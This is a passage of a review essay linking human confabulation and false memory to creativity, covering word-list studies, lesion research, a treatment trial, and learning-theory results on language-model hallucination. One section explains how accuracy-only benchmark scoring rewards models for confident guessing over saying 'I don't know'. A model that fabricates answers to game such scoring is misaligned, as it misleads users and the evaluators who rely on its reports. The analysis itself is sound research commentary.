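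Studies of four and ten confabulators can refute a claim about all patients, because a single exception is enough, but they cannot give reliable rates or show how often two deficits occur together by chance. The views the two sides share depend less on sample size. Both hold that the brain routinely activates unsuitable memories, and that a further process, somewhere low in the middle of the frontal lobes, normally rejects them.

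Nahum and colleagues also mention a rare group of patients who fail the filter tasks but do not confabulate. They are disoriented and behave in ways that make no sense in a hospital, but they hardly speak or answer questions. A broken filter leads to false statements only in someone who still produces statements. These studies lack the opposite comparison, a patient with a broken filter whose ability to invent is fully intact. They tested memory, attention and fluency, but did not ask patients to make up a story or find a new use for a familiar object.

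## Human studies of whether false memory and creative thinking share a process

Experimental psychologists have measured false memory and creative thinking in the same people, usually healthy students or paid online volunteers. Neurologists have tested creative thinking in people with brain damage. Their results suggest that false memories and new ideas draw on some of the same material. But false memory is linked much less strongly to how original people's ideas are than to how many they have.

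### Three laboratory tests

Most of these studies induce false memories with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure. Participants study a list of words that are all associated with one missing word, called the critical lure. For example, one list used in *False memory susceptibility is correlated with categorisation ability in humans* (Hunt and Chittka, 2014) begins "mad, fear, hate, rage, temper, fury", and its critical lure is "anger". Participants then write down the words they remember (recall) or pick them out from a larger set (recognition), and many include "anger". Hunt and Chittka's 39 students wrote down 41% of the critical lures on average, although they were told not to guess.

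*Adaptive false memory* (Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes two main explanations for why people remember a word that was not on the list. The first involves a step that generates words and a check that fails. Each word on the list activates its associates, which brings "anger" to mind, and the person then makes a source-monitoring error by taking it for a word on the list. In the second, people form a memory of the list's theme and accept whatever fits it. The effect persists even when participants know about it in advance.

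Two other tests measure creative thinking. The alternate-uses test measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Participants list uses for an object such as a brick, and raters count the uses and judge how original they are. The remote-associates test measures convergent thinking, the ability to find the one answer that satisfies several constraints. For example, given "eight", "skate" and "stick", the participant must find "figure", which forms a phrase with each.

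False memories can help people with the remote-associates test. Dewhurst and colleagues cite an experiment by Howe and others in which studying a word list made it easier to solve problems whose answer was the critical lure, but only for people who had falsely recalled the lure. In *Positive consequences of false memories*, which tested children and adults, false memories from lists about survival helped more than those from neutral lists. A word that counts as an error in the memory test can therefore be the right answer to a remote-associates problem. But both tests depend by design on how readily one word brings another to mind, so a correlation between them reveals little about creativity in general.

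### Do creative people have more false memories?

In 2011 Stephen Dewhurst and others gave 55 people the word lists and both creativity tests. People who did well on the remote associates test falsely recognised more critical lures, but people who did well on the alternate uses test did not. In *Linking creativity and false memory*, Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021) suspected that the scoring explained this difference, because Dewhurst's group had rated only the originality of the uses, not their number.

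Thakral and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 52 online workers in their late teens or twenties. Participants studied eight lists of 12 words and took a memory test. They then spent eight minutes listing uses for a brick and eight minutes on 24 remote-associates problems. In the first experiment they picked out 58% of the words they had studied, 51% of the critical lures and 9% of unrelated words. The researchers combined the number of uses, their variety, their appropriateness and their level of detail into a single quantity score, and scored originality separately. The three creativity scores correlated with false recognition as follows:

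| Creativity score | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote associates solved | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Quantity of uses | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Originality of uses | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Only the quantity score correlated strongly with false memories in both experiments. Neither correlation with originality was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The second experiment also included a recall test, and quantity again predicted false memories, although the false-recall score was noisy (its internal consistency was 0.48, where 0.7 is the usual minimum). Samples of this size also give imprecise estimates. With 52 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.68.

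Of the two alternate-uses scores, originality is closer to useful novelty, because raters gave high marks only to uses that were both unusual and suitable. A long list of ordinary uses can earn a high quantity score. Thakral and colleagues therefore found mostly a link between false memory and how much a person produces. Effort or willingness to respond may explain part of that link. In both experiments, people who recognised more lures also recognised more of the words they had studied, with a correlation of 0.39. Someone who pays closer attention to the lists, marks more words as studied and types for the full eight minutes would score higher on all of these measures.

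Schacter, one of Thakral's co-authors, has described the link broadly, as a tendency for people who excel at divergent thinking to be more prone to memory distortions (Harvard Magazine, *Can Memory Be Related to Creative Cognition?*, 2025). *Are Creative People More Susceptible to False Memory?*, a preprint reporting a larger study, gives reason for caution. In it, 196 younger and 138 older adults took four memory tests and listed uses for two objects. The number of uses people listed was linked to false recognition on only one of the tests, for one of the objects, and only in the younger adults. When the researchers combined the tests to estimate the underlying abilities, younger adults with more original ideas had fewer false memories.

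It isn't clear that some people are generally more prone to false memory than others. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, gave people the word lists, a test that presents misleading information after an event, and a test of whether imagining an event makes people surer that it happened. Many of the correlations between errors on the three tests were null, and the significant ones were small. So even if creativity were firmly linked to false memory on the word lists, the link might not extend to other kinds of false memory.

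### Remembering and imagining as recombination

Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis's constructive episodic simulation hypothesis offers a reason to expect a link between false memory and creative thinking. They propose that people remember an event by retrieving separate details and putting them together, and imagine an event by combining details from several memories. Someone planning a holiday might picture a friend from one trip on the beach from another. The same ability to recombine details can later produce a false memory of the friend on that beach. Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques apply this reasoning to several kinds of memory distortion, which they regard as by-products of otherwise useful processes.

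If false memory and creative thinking share a process that generates both, anything that increases the retrieval and recombination of details should increase both ideas and false memories, and damage to the process should reduce both. Some changes could still affect only one, because a person might recognise an imagined combination as imagined.

The first prediction has some experimental support. Schacter's group gives participants brief training in recalling the details of a particular past event. Thakral and colleagues report that just after this training, people list more uses for objects, though not more original ones, and do no better on remote associates. In a separate 2019 experiment, the same training increased false recall of critical lures. Magnetic stimulation that disrupted the hippocampus reduced both the detail in imagined events and the number of uses people listed. These results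 are better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the process themselves, so differences in character or diligence cannot explain them. But, like the correlations, they fit both a single mechanism and a shared generator with a separate check.

Dewhurst and colleagues changed what people were imagining while they studied the lists. They divided 120 students into five groups of 24. Four groups thought about a past or future holiday, or about planning one, and rated how relevant each word was to it. The fifth group rated how pleasant the words were. A surprise recall test followed. The groups falsely recalled the following average numbers of critical lures, out of six:

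| What participants thought about | Lures falsely recalled |
|---|---|
| Future holiday, planning | 2.33 |
| Future holiday | 2.17 |
| Past holiday, planning | 1.33 |
| Past holiday | 1.33 |
| Pleasantness of the words | 0.58 |

Whether participants thought about the past or the future accounted for 19% of the variance in false recall that remained after allowing for the other factors, a large effect. The groups didn't differ reliably in correct recall or in the number of unrelated words they wrote down by mistake, which averaged less than one per person. If imagining the future had just made people less careful, those mistakes should have increased too, although with so few, a small increase would have been hard to detect. The increase in lures alone suggests that imagining a future event activates related words more strongly.

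A second experiment, with 80 students and a recognition test, supports this interpretation. When each list appeared as a block, students accepted 66% of the lures after thinking about the future and 56% after thinking about the past. When the researchers mixed the lists, which hid their themes, the difference disappeared. Both experiments show that one kind of imagining produces false memories. Neither measured creativity, so they don't show whether imaginative people have more false memories.

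### Producing the missing word and rejecting it

If a generator brings the lure to mind and a separate check rejects it, the strength of each should independently predict false memory. Gatti, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024) tested this with 64 Italian students in *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task*. They measured semantic memory, or knowledge of meanings, by how much faster a student identified a word after seeing a related one. They measured episodic memory, or memory for particular experiences, by how well the student could tell studied words from new ones.

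Students with stronger semantic memory falsely recognised more critical lures, while those with stronger episodic memory falsely recognised fewer. The two memory scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.09), so two students who think of "anger" equally readily may differ in how often they accept it as a word from the list. We would expect this pattern if production and rejection were separate, but the evidence is modest. The semantic effect was barely statistically significant, and the episodic test closely resembled the recognition test it was meant to predict. Memory for the colour of the words, a more direct measure of source monitoring, did not predict false recognition.

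The largest recent study of this kind also emphasises rejection. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, analysed 202 people who took the word-list test and six other memory tasks. From these tasks they computed two scores:

- Specificity is memory for distinguishing details. In one task, participants had to tell a hammer they had seen from a similar one, and in another they had to remember the exact colour of an object.
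- Generalisation is the ability to go beyond what one has seen. In one task, participants learned that coffee went with a blanket and the blanket with cherries, and then had to infer that coffee went with cherries.

People who generalised better had slightly fewer false memories (a correlation of −0.15), although they should have had more if false memories were a by-product of drawing connections. After Warner and colleagues controlled for memory for detail, generalisation was unrelated to false recall, while people with better memory for detail still had fewer false memories (a standardised coefficient of −0.19). Better generalisers also correctly recalled more words from the lists. This suggests that people can become better at drawing connections without making more false claims about what they saw. But connecting coffee with cherries has a single correct answer, and Warner and colleagues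 did not test whether people could produce original ideas.

Hunt and Chittka had found the opposite. Their students had to pick out the two words that did not belong in a set of five, such as "crouch" and "medicine" among "curve", "arc" and "bend". Those who made fewer errors falsely recalled more lures (a rank correlation of −0.345 between the two kinds of error). The correlation with false recognition was weaker and not significant. The 2026 study deserves more weight because it was five times as large and used four measures of generalisation. However, Hunt and Chittka's test depends on verbal associations, as the word lists do, whereas Warner and colleagues used faces, scenes, objects and cartoon animals. Both results could be right if strong verbal associations cause false memories but a general ability to infer does not.

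Inference does sometimes cause false memories. Warner and colleagues describe experiments by Carpenter and Schacter in which people linked two events and later remembered details of one as part of the other. They made these errors only when they had linked the events correctly, and only after a test had prompted them to make the link. A useful inference can therefore cause a particular error even if people who are good at inference don't make more errors overall.

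In *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation*, participants primed to think intuitively falsely recalled more lures but did not falsely recognise more of them. The researchers attribute this to weaker inhibition of words that had already come to mind, but they inferred this from the type of test and did not observe the inhibition itself.

### Creative thinking after brain damage

If confabulation came from overactive generation of ideas, the brain damage that causes it might also make people more inventive. The effect on creativity is harder to predict if the damage instead impairs the process that checks ideas, because creative work also requires selection. A patient who can no longer select might have plenty of ideas and still do badly on a test of originality.

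*The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* (Jung, Mead and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies of patients with brain damage. In the first, by Shamay-Tsoory and others, 40 patients took part. Those with damage to the right medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, had less original ideas. Those with damage to the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is lower and further to the side, had high originality scores, but there were only seven of them. In the second, by Abraham and others, 29 patients with frontal damage had fewer and less original ideas, but those with damage at the very front did better on a test of how much examples constrain what people invent. Brain damage can therefore help with some creative tasks, perhaps by weakening habits that get in the way. However, theories of confabulation emphasise a region low in the middle of the frontal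 lobes, not the left inferior frontal gyrus.

Some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease in which the frontal and temporal lobes degenerate, start making art or make more of it, which has given the disease a reputation for releasing artistic talent. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* (de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues, 2014) collected published reports on artistic change in 53 patients with various neurological diseases. Ten had the behavioural form of this dementia, which mainly changes conduct and judgement, and of those ten, four had begun to make art and four were making more than before. Doctors tend to write up patients who surprise them, so these reports don't show how common such changes are. When de Souza and others gave a standard test of divergent thinking to 17 patients with the behavioural form, the patients did worse than healthy people on the number, variety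 and originality of their ideas. Some of the patients' answers counted as original only because they were repetitive or sexually disinhibited in ways that healthy people's answers were not.

Fusi, Crepaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia*, found five studies that used standard tests, and all five showed some decline. They suggest that the disease increases the drive to produce things without increasing creativity. They also conclude that patients with the behavioural form can still come up with many ideas but cannot recombine them flexibly. The evidence that these patients can still come up with many ideas is thin. One study of nine such patients found a near-normal number of ideas on a drawing task, but the two larger studies of this group, with 17 and 15 patients, found fewer ideas than in healthy people.

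The clearest evidence that one process generates both false memories and creative ideas comes from patients with hippocampal damage. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients who have lost both hippocampi struggle to picture past events, future events and fictitious scenes, though some researchers dispute this. Thakral and colleagues note that patients with memory impairments also do worse at divergent thinking. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right that patients who have lost both hippocampi do not confabulate, then the same injury reduces true memories, false memories and inventions.

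Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Gilboa and Moscovitch place the quick feeling that a memory is right, can also impair imagination. In all three studies that McCormick and colleagues found, patients with this damage did poorly at imagining future or fictitious scenes. In another study, however, similar patients described a single moment from a future event in as much detail as healthy people did, while patients with hippocampal damage could not. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus builds individual scenes, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex starts the process and moves it from one scene to the next. If so, the prefrontal region helps direct the generation of scenes as well as check the results, so damage there would not show the effect of losing the check alone.

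The available evidence does not suggest that the brain damage that causes confabulation makes people more creative. Damage in or near the same area tends to make ideas less original and imagined events poorer, which counts against the idea that confabulators simply have too much imagination. But the comparison is indirect, because the patients in the creativity studies were not selected for confabulation, and lesions a few centimetres apart can have quite different effects.

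Word lists cannot fill this gap, because damage to a region associated with confabulation can reduce the kind of false memory that most studies of creativity measure. Warner and colleagues cite a study by Warren and others in which patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage falsely recalled unusually few critical lures, the words that fit a list's theme but were not on it. This is possibly because these patients no longer pick up the theme and so never think of the missing word.

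### A treatment for confabulation

Researchers could directly test whether confabulation and invention are separable by measuring both before and after a treatment that reduces confabulation. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled trial of such a treatment (*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, 2017). They recruited 20 patients at a hospital in Granada, all of whom had confabulated for at least three months and acted on their false beliefs. Ten started treatment immediately, and the other ten started after three weeks.

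The treatment consisted of nine sessions over three weeks. In each session:

1. The patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories, or photographs from the patient's own life. Some items were objects that the patient had to imagine.
2. The patient recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes, and said where each one had come from.
3. After each recall, the therapist went through every answer and showed the original material again, so that the patient could not dispute an error.
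4. The therapist told the patient to think before answering, and that giving no answer was better than guessing.

Triviño and colleagues measured the results in separate sessions with new material and no feedback. The average scores were:

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
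| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell by 2.85 standard deviations, a very large effect. Patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so the fall did not come from keeping quiet, which the therapist's advice might have encouraged. Their correct answers nearly doubled. Five patients from the waiting group later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Relatives reported fewer arguments at home, and only two of the 15 treated patients still acted on false beliefs.

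Other abilities changed much less. On standard tests, the 15 patients produced fewer wrong words when recalling a list and accepted fewer false items, but they recalled hardly any more of the correct words. The number of animals they could name in a limited time rose from 8.7 to 9.8, a change that could be due to chance. Triviño and colleagues infer that the patients' ability to verify memories had survived the injury but that they were not using it. They doubt three weeks of practice could have rebuilt a process the injury had destroyed.

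The trial was small, the therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting patients received no alternative form of attention. The researchers also analysed the first 12 patients before deciding to recruit more, which can exaggerate an effect. There is little evidence that the benefit lasts. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, and only one was tested at 18 months.

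Triviño and colleagues did not measure creative ability. Naming animals requires patients to retrieve familiar words rather than think of anything new, and these patients' scores were so low at the start that a further loss would have been hard to detect. The closest thing to invention in the data is fantastic confabulation, such as the belief that the hospital was an art exhibition. Twelve of the 20 patients had such beliefs before treatment, and two of the 15 treated patients still had them afterwards. The patients may have learned to reject such stories when they came to mind, or the stories may have stopped forming. Asking the same patients to make up a story or list uses for a brick, before and after treatment, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

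## Learning theory: when avoiding errors costs variety

Triviño and colleagues' trial left open whether people who stop confabulating also become less inventive. Theorists have approached the same question for language models by proving what any program that learns from text must do. Some of their theorems show that avoiding errors either worsens the statistical match with the training text or narrows the range of correct output. The theorems do not measure whether new output is useful, so several writers' conclusion that creativity requires hallucination does not follow from them.

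### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about what a woman called Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, and where, and why. They assume ideal conditions: the training text consists of n true statements drawn at random, and the model produces statements without a prompt. A calibrated model must still produce falsehoods, for the following reasons:

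1. Some true statements are missing from the training text. To estimate how often such statements would turn up in further text, count the training statements that occur exactly once and divide by n. This works because a training statement picked at random is new relative to all the others exactly when it occurs only once.
2. A calibrated model must give the missing statements roughly their fair share of probability. Suppose we group statements by the probability the model gives them. Calibration means that this probability matches the average frequency of the group's members in real text. If the model gave every unseen statement a probability of zero, that group would fail the test, because some of its members do occur.
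3. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. Nearly all the probability it gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones.

The rate of false statements is thus at least roughly the share of training statements that occur once. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − ε,

h ≥ m − c − 3r/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε) / n)

where h is the model's rate of false statements, m is the share of training statements that occur exactly once, c is the model's miscalibration (0 if it is perfectly calibrated), and r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.

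Suppose the training text contains a million statements about lunches, of which 200,000 occur once, and there are a million false lunches for every true one. Then m = 0.2 and r = 0.000001. For 99% certainty, ε = 0.01, so the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore produce false statements at least 19.3% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum falls to 4.3%, and above about 0.19 the bound gives no minimum. Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than m. It repeats seen statements most of the time and otherwise picks unseen ones at random. This shows that, in general, the bound can't be made much stronger.

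The bound does not explain why a model gives a student a false citation. Kalai and Vempala point out that most articles appear in several places, such as indexes, CVs and university web pages, so few are facts seen only once. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

The bound also does not apply to facts that follow a rule. Perhaps nobody had ever written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can generate this statement without risk. People know that they can make up such an inequality, provided it is correct, but not a book title. Kalai and Vempala think language models may be able to represent the same distinction.

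### From generating answers to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other kinds of error. It relates generating a valid answer to judging whether a given answer is valid. The paper divides all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. In the judging task, half the strings come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.

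Any language model can be made to do this task. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the rate at which it misjudges strings ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce strings above the threshold, which is a weak measure of miscalibration. The proof adds up the two ways of misjudging a string:

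- The model may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model generates an accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- The model may reject a valid string. Rejected valid strings add half their share of the training text to err_iiv. The model generates strings below the threshold about as often as the training text contains them, give or take δ. At most |V|/|E| of its output can be valid strings of this kind, because there are only |V| valid strings and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

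When a model answers prompts, each prompt has its own valid answers and errors, and the first correction becomes the largest number of valid answers for any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is 2/364, or about 0.005.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their full theorem includes corrections that lower this minimum to about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on a hundred million examples.

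Ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model produced strings above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the discrepancy. But a model can avoid errors if δ is allowed to be large. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers the questions its database and calculator cover and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

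Some errors can be removed without making the model abstain. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3's errors came from a poor model of spelling, not from a gap in its training text. A better model of spelling reduces misjudgements, which lowers the minimum error rate. It also lets the language model answer correctly about words nobody has asked about before. In areas governed by rules, accuracy and useful novelty can therefore improve together.

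The inequality also gives different results for the novelist's and the student's prompts. The student's prompt has one or a few valid citations and an enormous number of wrong ones. Almost any plausible citation is valid for the novelist's prompt, so |V|/|E| is large and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. The bound therefore does not limit how freely a model can invent when the prompt permits invention.

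### When a guess is worth making

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking discourages this. If a right answer earns one point, a model that guesses a birthday at random can expect 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

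Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 75% confidence the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so answering and abstaining are equally good. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be two thirds.)

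This rule changes when a model answers but need not change the ideas it can produce. It also rewards a model for stating a new result that it has good reason to believe. But a conjecture with a 30% chance of being true would lose 1.8 points on average, however valuable it would be if true, so the model would score better by not stating it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, besides giving a right or wrong answer or saying "I don't know", a model can hedge or ask a question. A marking scheme that gave no credit for a clearly labelled guess could suppress useful novelty along with false assertions.

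### Valid output from a narrow range

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models generation as a game without probabilities. It defines a language as a set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. The generator has a list of candidate languages, each containing infinitely many strings, and an opponent secretly picks one as the target. The opponent then reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must output a string that the opponent has not yet revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether that string belongs to the target. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of turns, every string it outputs belongs to the target.

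Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always succeed if the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that the same information is generally not enough to identify which candidate is the target.

Sets of integers illustrate the difference. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer n, the set of integers from n upwards. The opponent has revealed the numbers from 0 to 5. If the generator always outputs a number larger than any it has seen, it will never be wrong, because every candidate that fits the examples contains that number. It does not need to know whether −1 is valid. But if the target is the set of all integers, the generator will miss every negative number.

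The general method has the same weakness. The generator keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and draws its output from a candidate near the end of the chain (*On Characterizations for Language Generation*, 2024). Eventually the target enters the chain, and every candidate after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid. However, these subsets may keep shrinking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early invalid strings to hallucination and the later shrinkage to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of what it should.

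*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for many collections of languages, no method can avoid this loss. A generator that learns from valid examples alone cannot guarantee both validity and full breadth, which is the ability to produce every valid string. For an example using the integers, suppose that some generator could eventually produce all the unrevealed members of any target and nothing else. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The target might be the integers from 0 upwards, so the generator must eventually stop producing negative numbers. The opponent then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator stops producing numbers below −1, then reveals −2, and so on. Repeated forever, this process reveals every integer, so the target is the set of all integers. But the generator has excluded valid numbers infinitely often,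 which contradicts the assumption.

Full breadth is a demanding standard, and later papers ask how much of it a generator can keep:

- *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) puts the target's strings in a fixed order and measures how much of each initial stretch the generator covers. By this measure, validity is compatible with essentially perfect breadth. But the gaps can cluster, so that in the worst case validity forces a local form of mode collapse.
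- *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires the generator to achieve breadth in time. Generators that make no errors then fail in general, while generators that make rare errors can succeed.
- *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a fixed rate of errors without such time limits. For some collections, more errors do not buy any more breadth. The paper leaves open whether there are collections for which they do.

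Tolerating errors therefore allows more variety only under some conditions. The time-sensitive result is the best support for this trade-off, though even in that result the necessary errors are rare.

### Does creativity require hallucination?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the same mechanisms produce original text and plausible falsehoods. The bounds described above cannot show this, because they apply to any learning algorithm, whatever its internal structure, and relate only its inputs to its outputs. They would hold for a model with one mechanism, a model with a shared generator and a separate check, or a model with two generators.

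*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) credits Lee's 2023 argument with establishing the link between hallucination and creativity by rigorous mathematics. Lee defines creativity by how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

creativity = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log N

where p_i is the probability of token i and N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1 if it considers all tokens equally likely. Lee also treats this spread of probability as the main driver of hallucination. Then Lee assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity, and from this derives the proposition that creativity is higher when hallucination is present. The conclusion is therefore little more than the assumption restated. Lee also proposes that there is an ideal balance between the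 two, but offers this as a conjecture.

The definition of creativity also ignores whether the output is any good. If the vocabulary were the 365 dates of the year, a model with no information about someone's birthday would spread its probability evenly and score 1, the highest possible creativity. A model that worked out the only correct solution to a hard problem and put all its probability on it would score 0.

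Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a theorem that seems to support the same conclusion. They count a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, such a model will almost certainly give some probability to false statements. Giving up calibration does not help, because if the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates on one, it has no way to choose a true one.

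The theorem also shows that, under these assumptions, stopping a model from saying anything new would lose little useful novelty. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. With probability at least 1 − ε, the share of a model's new statements that are false is at least 1 − K/(ε|U|). If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the new statements are false.

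The result is this extreme because the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Useful novelty is possible only when something in the training text makes some unseen statements more likely than others. Kalai and Vempala partly allow for this with a factor that limits how much more likely than average an unseen fact can be. Their bound weakens as this factor grows. They note that if many people eat predictable lunches, the factor becomes prohibitively large, and that a model could then learn the patterns and hallucinate less.

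Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment in which they trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. These models predict each word from the previous one to six words. Human and AI judges then decided whether each new text could be a review. The more often a model departed from its training text, the more often the judges rejected its output. However, Kalai and Vempala observe that models that use only the previous two words mostly generate gibberish. The judges also did not assess whether anything in the texts was true. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about modern models that can write a coherent new review.

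In other impossibility results, "hallucination" does not imply falsehood. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that combines several components will be more confident than those components justify. The paper notes that the resulting answer may still be correct.

Breadth in the theorems on generation in the limit also differs from useful novelty. A generator that repeated each string after the opponent revealed it would eventually cover the whole target without error, but none of its output would be original. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) rules this out by counting only strings the opponent has not yet revealed. But any such string counts, however trivial. For example, the generator that keeps outputting larger integers produces something new and valid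 every time without being inventive.

Useful work rarely needs full breadth. A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one that works, not every possible proof. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that a generator can keep producing new, valid output forever after making only finitely many errors, so novelty does not require continuing error. Mode collapse becomes a practical problem when the valuable ideas are among the valid outputs that the generator does not produce. The theorems cannot show whether this is the case, because they do not distinguish valuable strings from other valid ones.

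### Abstention and feedback

A model can avoid false statements by answering "I don't know", which does not count as an error. The calibration bound and the bound from the judging task both permit this if the model stops matching the statistics of its training text. Das and Srivastava's theorem also permits it, because a model that repeats only seen statements does not innovate. But a model that abstains on everything unseen withholds correct conjectures as well as fabrications.

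In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, abstention doesn't restore breadth, because a generator that declines to output −1 still leaves it out. Saying that −1 may be valid would keep the number available without asserting anything false, but the game's rules don't include labelled guesses. The conflict is therefore between covering everything and never asserting an error, which doesn't show that a generator must stop forming uncertain candidates.

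Negative examples remove the conflict. Suppose the opponent goes through every possible string and labels each one valid or invalid. Any wrong candidate disagrees with the target about at least one string, so the generator can discard that candidate once that string is labeled. Only finitely many candidates come before the target on the numbered list, so after a finite time the target is the first remaining candidate. The generator can then produce every valid string and no invalid ones. In the integer example, learning that −5 is valid and −6 is not immediately identifies the target.

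The same reasoning applies to a separate check. A check built only from valid examples, such as the numbers from 0 to 5, provides no basis for deciding whether −1 should pass. Letting it through risks an error, and blocking it may suppress something new and valid. A better check needs labelled mistakes or evidence from outside the training text. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest, but do not prove, that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

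In theory, a limited amount of feedback may not be enough. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) studies a generator that can ask whether particular strings belong to the target language. Asking finitely many questions doesn't let it handle more collections of languages than asking none, but asking unlimited questions does. This is a worst-case result about valid generation, not breadth. Real feedback also differs from a yes or no about a single string, because a model trained on corrections may generalise to statements that nobody has marked.

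## Correlational studies: do inventive outputs and inventive models fabricate more?

The theorems cannot show whether the inventive outputs of real models are also the false ones. Of the three studies that bear most directly on this, two found that creativity and hallucination rise together, while the third and largest found that one falls as the other rises. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared (outputs, temperatures or models) and what they counted as creative.

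### Do false replies read more like stories?

Sui and colleagues, who suspect a close tie between confabulation and storytelling, looked for it in three datasets of conversational replies. They trained a classifier to tell stories from other posts on Reddit, then used it to score how story-like each reply was, from 0 to 1. They call this property narrativity. In all three datasets, the replies labelled as hallucinated had the highest average:

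| Dataset | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

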